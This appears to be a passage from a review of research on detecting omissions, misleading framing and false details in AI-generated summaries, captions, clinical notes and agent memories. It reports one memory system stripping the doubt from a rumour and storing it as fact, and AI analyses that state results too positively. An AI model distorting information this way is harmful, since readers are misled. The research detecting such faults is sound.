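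A fact-checker comparing a story with its source article can miss an accountability distortion, because the story may not contradict the article. Park and colleagues measured how often this happens by checking stories claim by claim, excluding those about neutral events such as trade and sport. Of the remaining 1,445 stories, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34.0% of those 562 (about 191), and both judges found the same kind of distortion in only 27 (4.8%).

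Nobody labelled a random sample of the stories by hand, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. Even the lower figure shows that a story can pass such a check and still hide who was responsible. The check tested only for contradictions, which is more lenient than testing whether the article supports every statement. A strict support check would probably have rejected many of the 562 stories for invented details, though often for harmless ones unrelated to the hidden attacker.

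Among the distortions that concerned a perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4% made the perpetrator seem less responsible. Stories told by neutral observers did this in 35 of 42 cases, while those told by bereaved relatives more often made the perpetrator look worse. Asking for a neutral tone may therefore make it more likely that a perpetrator seems less responsible, although each article had only one narrator, so differences between articles could explain part of the pattern.

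### Disagreement about which changes are fair

Three of the authors relabelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed, including 32 where the disagreement was about whether there was any distortion. All three gave the same answer in 13 of those 32, with a kappa of 0.38. Park and colleagues describe this as convergence, but the agreement seems too low for that.

In the other 18 cases, both judges had seen a distortion but disagreed about whether the narrator's perspective warranted it. The authors were unanimous in only two of these cases, and their agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.07). One author considered 15 of the 18 changes warranted and none unwarranted, while another considered two warranted and 12 unwarranted.

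These cases were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure agreement on ordinary ones. Even so, if people who designed the categories cannot agree on whether a change is fair, no single score will match all of them. Park and colleagues therefore publish each judge's verdict separately and suggest that developers report how well a new detector agrees with each judge.

The judges were also instructed that no perspective could justify changing who did what to whom. This helps explain why they excused fewer than 4% of the cases of causal fading but more than half of the selective omissions.

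### Edits that should not change the score

A useful metric should also give the same score when only the wording of a summary changes. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested this for six metrics, using summaries of science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways meant to keep its facts. It paraphrased the summary, simplified it, used synonyms, reduced its vocabulary, rephrased statements as equivalent negatives, shortened it, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

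MiniCheck and UniEval, which frames evaluation as answering questions, were the most stable, though both had trouble with equivalent negatives. AlignScore and SummaC-ZS, a metric built on an entailment model, were the least reliable. On the court judgments, AlignScore's scores fell sharply after a paraphrase that was supposed to keep the facts the same.

Scores also depended on how much source text a metric received. For each summary sentence, the researchers found the most similar passages in the source and kept the best score. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of a passage raised the average AlignScore for the same court summaries from 0.36 to 0.64. Mujahid and colleagues treat such increases as improvements, but they had no human labels for these summaries, so the higher scores may not be more accurate.

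In the legal and fiction collections, sentences that resembled many parts of the source usually got lower scores. A fair overall conclusion often resembles many parts of the source because it draws on the whole document. These metrics may therefore give a higher score to a summary that repeats one narrow result than to one that describes all the results fairly.

The test handles omissions poorly. One of its edits shortens the summary, and a metric counts as unstable if its score changes. If the shortening removed an important caveat, a metric that correctly lowered its score would look worse on this test. It would be better to test edits that remove minor details separately from edits that remove something readers need.

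### Punishing every lost fact

A metric that lowers its score for every missing fact has the opposite problem. Adeola (2026) studied this in *Focus On Facts* with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. Each test case had an original text, a longer rewrite with the same facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one case, the original is about particles moving past a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes the metal to beryllium.

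The model rated the near-copy with altered facts as closer to the original than the rewrite with the same facts in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. Adeola then trained it to prefer the rewrite. After training, it did so in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but it still preferred the altered near-copy in most cases.

Training also made the model worse at scoring summaries. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.206 to 0.020. Experts gave a perfect consistency rating to one summary of a story about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto, but training lowered its similarity to the article from 0.91 to 0.45. Adeola calls this an "omission penalty". Every summary leaves facts out, and the training examples had taught the model to treat any missing fact as a sign that two texts differ.

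Experts who rate consistency usually ignore omissions, which could explain some of the fall. But the correlation with relevance ratings, which do depend on what a summary includes, also fell, from 0.412 to 0.120. The trained model gave high similarity scores to many pairs of texts that differed in meaning, so the omission penalty may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits the earlier mouse study example, in which giving ten facts equal weight favoured the misleading summary.

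### False details that raise an image score

Similarity scores for images and captions have a related weakness. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, started with a short, correct description of a picture and added one plausible but false detail. For a picture of a log, for instance, they added "and zebras". They then measured how often the correct description scored higher:

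half-truth accuracy = Pr[s(I, A) > s(I, A⁻)]

Here s is the similarity score, I is the image, A is the correct description and A⁻ is the one with the false detail. Random guessing would score 50%. On everyday photographs from the COCO collection, CLIP scored 34.0%, so adding a false detail raised the similarity score about two times in three. When the false detail was a relation, such as elephants standing away from a log they were actually near, CLIP scored only 27.8%.

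Kargi and colleagues think this happens because CLIP learned to match pictures with whole captions. It can give a caption a high score for the right general content even if some details are wrong. CLIPScore uses the same kind of similarity, so adding something untrue to a caption could sometimes raise its score.

Retraining helped a great deal. The researchers split captions into objects and relations, and trained a version called CS-CLIP to rate each correct part higher than an altered one. It scored 76.4% on the COCO photographs and 66.2% on pictures from another collection. The researchers checked all 1,437 test comparisons by hand, which makes the improvement more convincing.

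But it would not help with captions like the false one for the Murmansk bridge, because every false detail in this test conflicts with something visible.

### Tracing one fact from source to summary

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) look for omissions by changing the source instead of the summary. Suppose a meeting transcript includes the statement that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The researchers change this to "nearly two thirds" and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall more if the summary repeats "nearly three quarters", which no longer fits the source, than if it only mentions "a large share".

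For a summary S with words or word pieces s_1 to s_T and a source X, the model's average log-likelihood is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ_t log p(s_t | X, s_1, …, s_(t−1))

The researchers make up to three altered sources, X_1 to X_K, and average the differences:

Δ = (1/K) × Σ_k [ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X_k)]
omission score = −Δ

In an invented example, ℓ falls from −2.00 to −2.10 for the exact summary and from −2.00 to −2.02 for the vague one. Their omission scores are therefore −0.10 and −0.02. The vague summary scores higher, so the method correctly treats it as more likely to have left the fact out.

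The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained the chosen fact, and the other left it out or made it vague. With four open models from 2023 and 2024, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. AUROC is the probability that a summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than one without it, and 0.5 is chance. The best competing method, an entailment model that checks whether the summary implies the fact, reached 0.640.

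Two further tests suggest the method responds to the chosen fact. When the researchers used changes meant for other examples, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage from the source also gave results near chance, but deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it.

However, the method also responds to wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source gave the right result, but changing it to "straightforward", a near-synonym of "simple", reversed the order of the two summaries. When the researchers adjusted for this by subtracting the average effect of harmless paraphrases, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below the entailment model's 0.640. Much of the method's original advantage may therefore have come from matching words.

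The comparison with other methods is also weaker than it looks. Karkehabadi and colleagues used their own adaptations of several competing methods. They could not obtain the official version of AlignScore, so they used a small substitute. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction faults, but leaving them out changed the results very little.

Some of the omissions were also minor, such as "several years" in place of "six years", which is less precise but would seldom mislead anyone. The 24 pairs about qualifications are closer to the problem of misleading context. A simpler version of the method, with one altered source, reached 0.766 on these pairs with the best model. In every case, the researchers had to choose the fact in advance, so an editor can't use the method to find out which missing facts matter.

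### Judges that look for missing facts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge can find the important omissions itself. They used notes from medical consultations, which AI systems now often draft. If a note omits a patient's drug allergy, every sentence in it may be true, but the next doctor could wrongly conclude that the drug is safe.

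The researchers prepared a complete note for each consultation and then introduced one fault. Their main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 complete notes. They tried eight versions of a judge built on an OpenAI model. Some versions checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether the note left out anything important.

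They first compared the judge's scores for each faulty note and its complete version. When the fault was an added or altered statement, the faulty note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

In practice, a judge sees one note and decides whether to flag it. The table compares three of the eight versions with two methods that list the facts first.

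| What the judge did | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checked support, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked support and completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checked support and completeness, average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listed the transcript's facts and checked them in one reply | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Listed the facts, then checked them in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |

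Asking about completeness mostly made the judge flag more notes, both complete and incomplete. For another judge, which Fox's company uses in its own products, an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without adding false alarms, but that judge was already flagging 12.1% of complete notes.

Fox and colleagues argue that "is anything missing?" is a hard question because an omission leaves no text to examine. A list of facts breaks it into easier questions, such as whether the note mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The multi-step method extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note and grades their importance. If a critical fact is absent, it flags the note and names the fact, which makes the warning much easier to check.

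The single-reply method uses a prompt that another AI system wrote while trying to improve the judge. It worked well only when the model had room to reason. In a smaller test without that room, it flagged 10.3% of notes with omissions and 9.6% of complete notes.

Both methods did better on critical omissions, of which the single-reply method found 58.9% and the separate-step method found 39.7%. A physician who helped write the paper reviewed ten notes on which the separate-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had produced which judgment, the physician agreed with the separate-step method every time. This is encouraging, though ten selected notes are a small sample.

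The false alarms would still be a burden. If one note in ten had an omission like those in the test, about 50% of warnings from the method with separate steps and about 60% from the single-reply method would be false. The methods also rarely detected when a note had lost its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. Such notes are less misleading, since a careful reader could find the fact.

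Results also depend on the model. A Gemini model given an ordinary prompt for a completeness score found about 20% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate between 0.9% and 3.6%, so the poor results for ordinary prompts in the table may not apply to every recent model. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most omissions. They caught only about a quarter to a third, roughly the same share as for factual errors.

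Deciding which details were important was difficult even in medicine. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without detailed guidance, their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.177. A different pair of models, given written rules, reached a kappa of 0.662 on a larger set.

### Judges asked whether a text misleads

A more direct approach is to ask a judge whether a reader would come away with a false belief. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) did this for the memories that AI agents store about their users, which can present a rumour as fact. In one test, a widely used memory system received the message "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The system dropped the doubt, added a date, and stored that Alice had been promoted to administrator around late July or early August 2026.

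Kwon gave two Claude models the original text and the stored memory, and asked whether the memory would mislead a later reader. The table compares the models with a program that uses word lists to detect changes such as lost signs of doubt and missing sources. The difficult examples use unusual phrases, chosen because the word lists don't contain them.

| Checker | Misleading memories found, real examples | Flags that were right, real examples | Misleading memories found, difficult examples |
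|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 91% | – |
| Word-list program | 95% | 73% | 58% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did very well on the difficult examples, with no false positives. It did much worse on memories that a real system had written, missing 14 of the 20 misleading ones. In its explanations, it often noted that the memory preserved the "core fact", so it seems to have checked whether the claim was still there and overlooked that the doubt about it was missing. An ordinary support check makes the same mistake, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had been asked about misleading readers.

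The samples are small, and the difference between the two Claude models on real examples is only four memories. Kwon tried only one wording of the question and relied on a single labeller, who gave the same label 70% of the time when relabelling 40 memories from another set. The word-list program's 95% may be too high, because only about a third of its flags were right on a separate collection of business emails. Still, the results suggest that a simple program can usefully supplement a judge when the fault involves recognisable wording, such as a dropped "reportedly".

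The standard models that Li and colleagues tested on news previews also tended to miss misleading omissions, and even the more accurate ones leaned towards rating previews as acceptable.

Another approach is to give the judge the right conclusion. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) does this for AI-written analyses of data, using a correct interpretation of the dataset that the model writing the analysis never saw. The judge decides separately whether the analysis changed a factual claim and whether it reached the right conclusion in language that was too positive or too negative. Celebrating a result that has another likely explanation would count as a change of tone even if every number was right. The judge no longer has to work out what the evidence supports, but someone has to supply a correct interpretation for every case, which is practical for a dataset with a known answer but much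 harder for a disputed news story.
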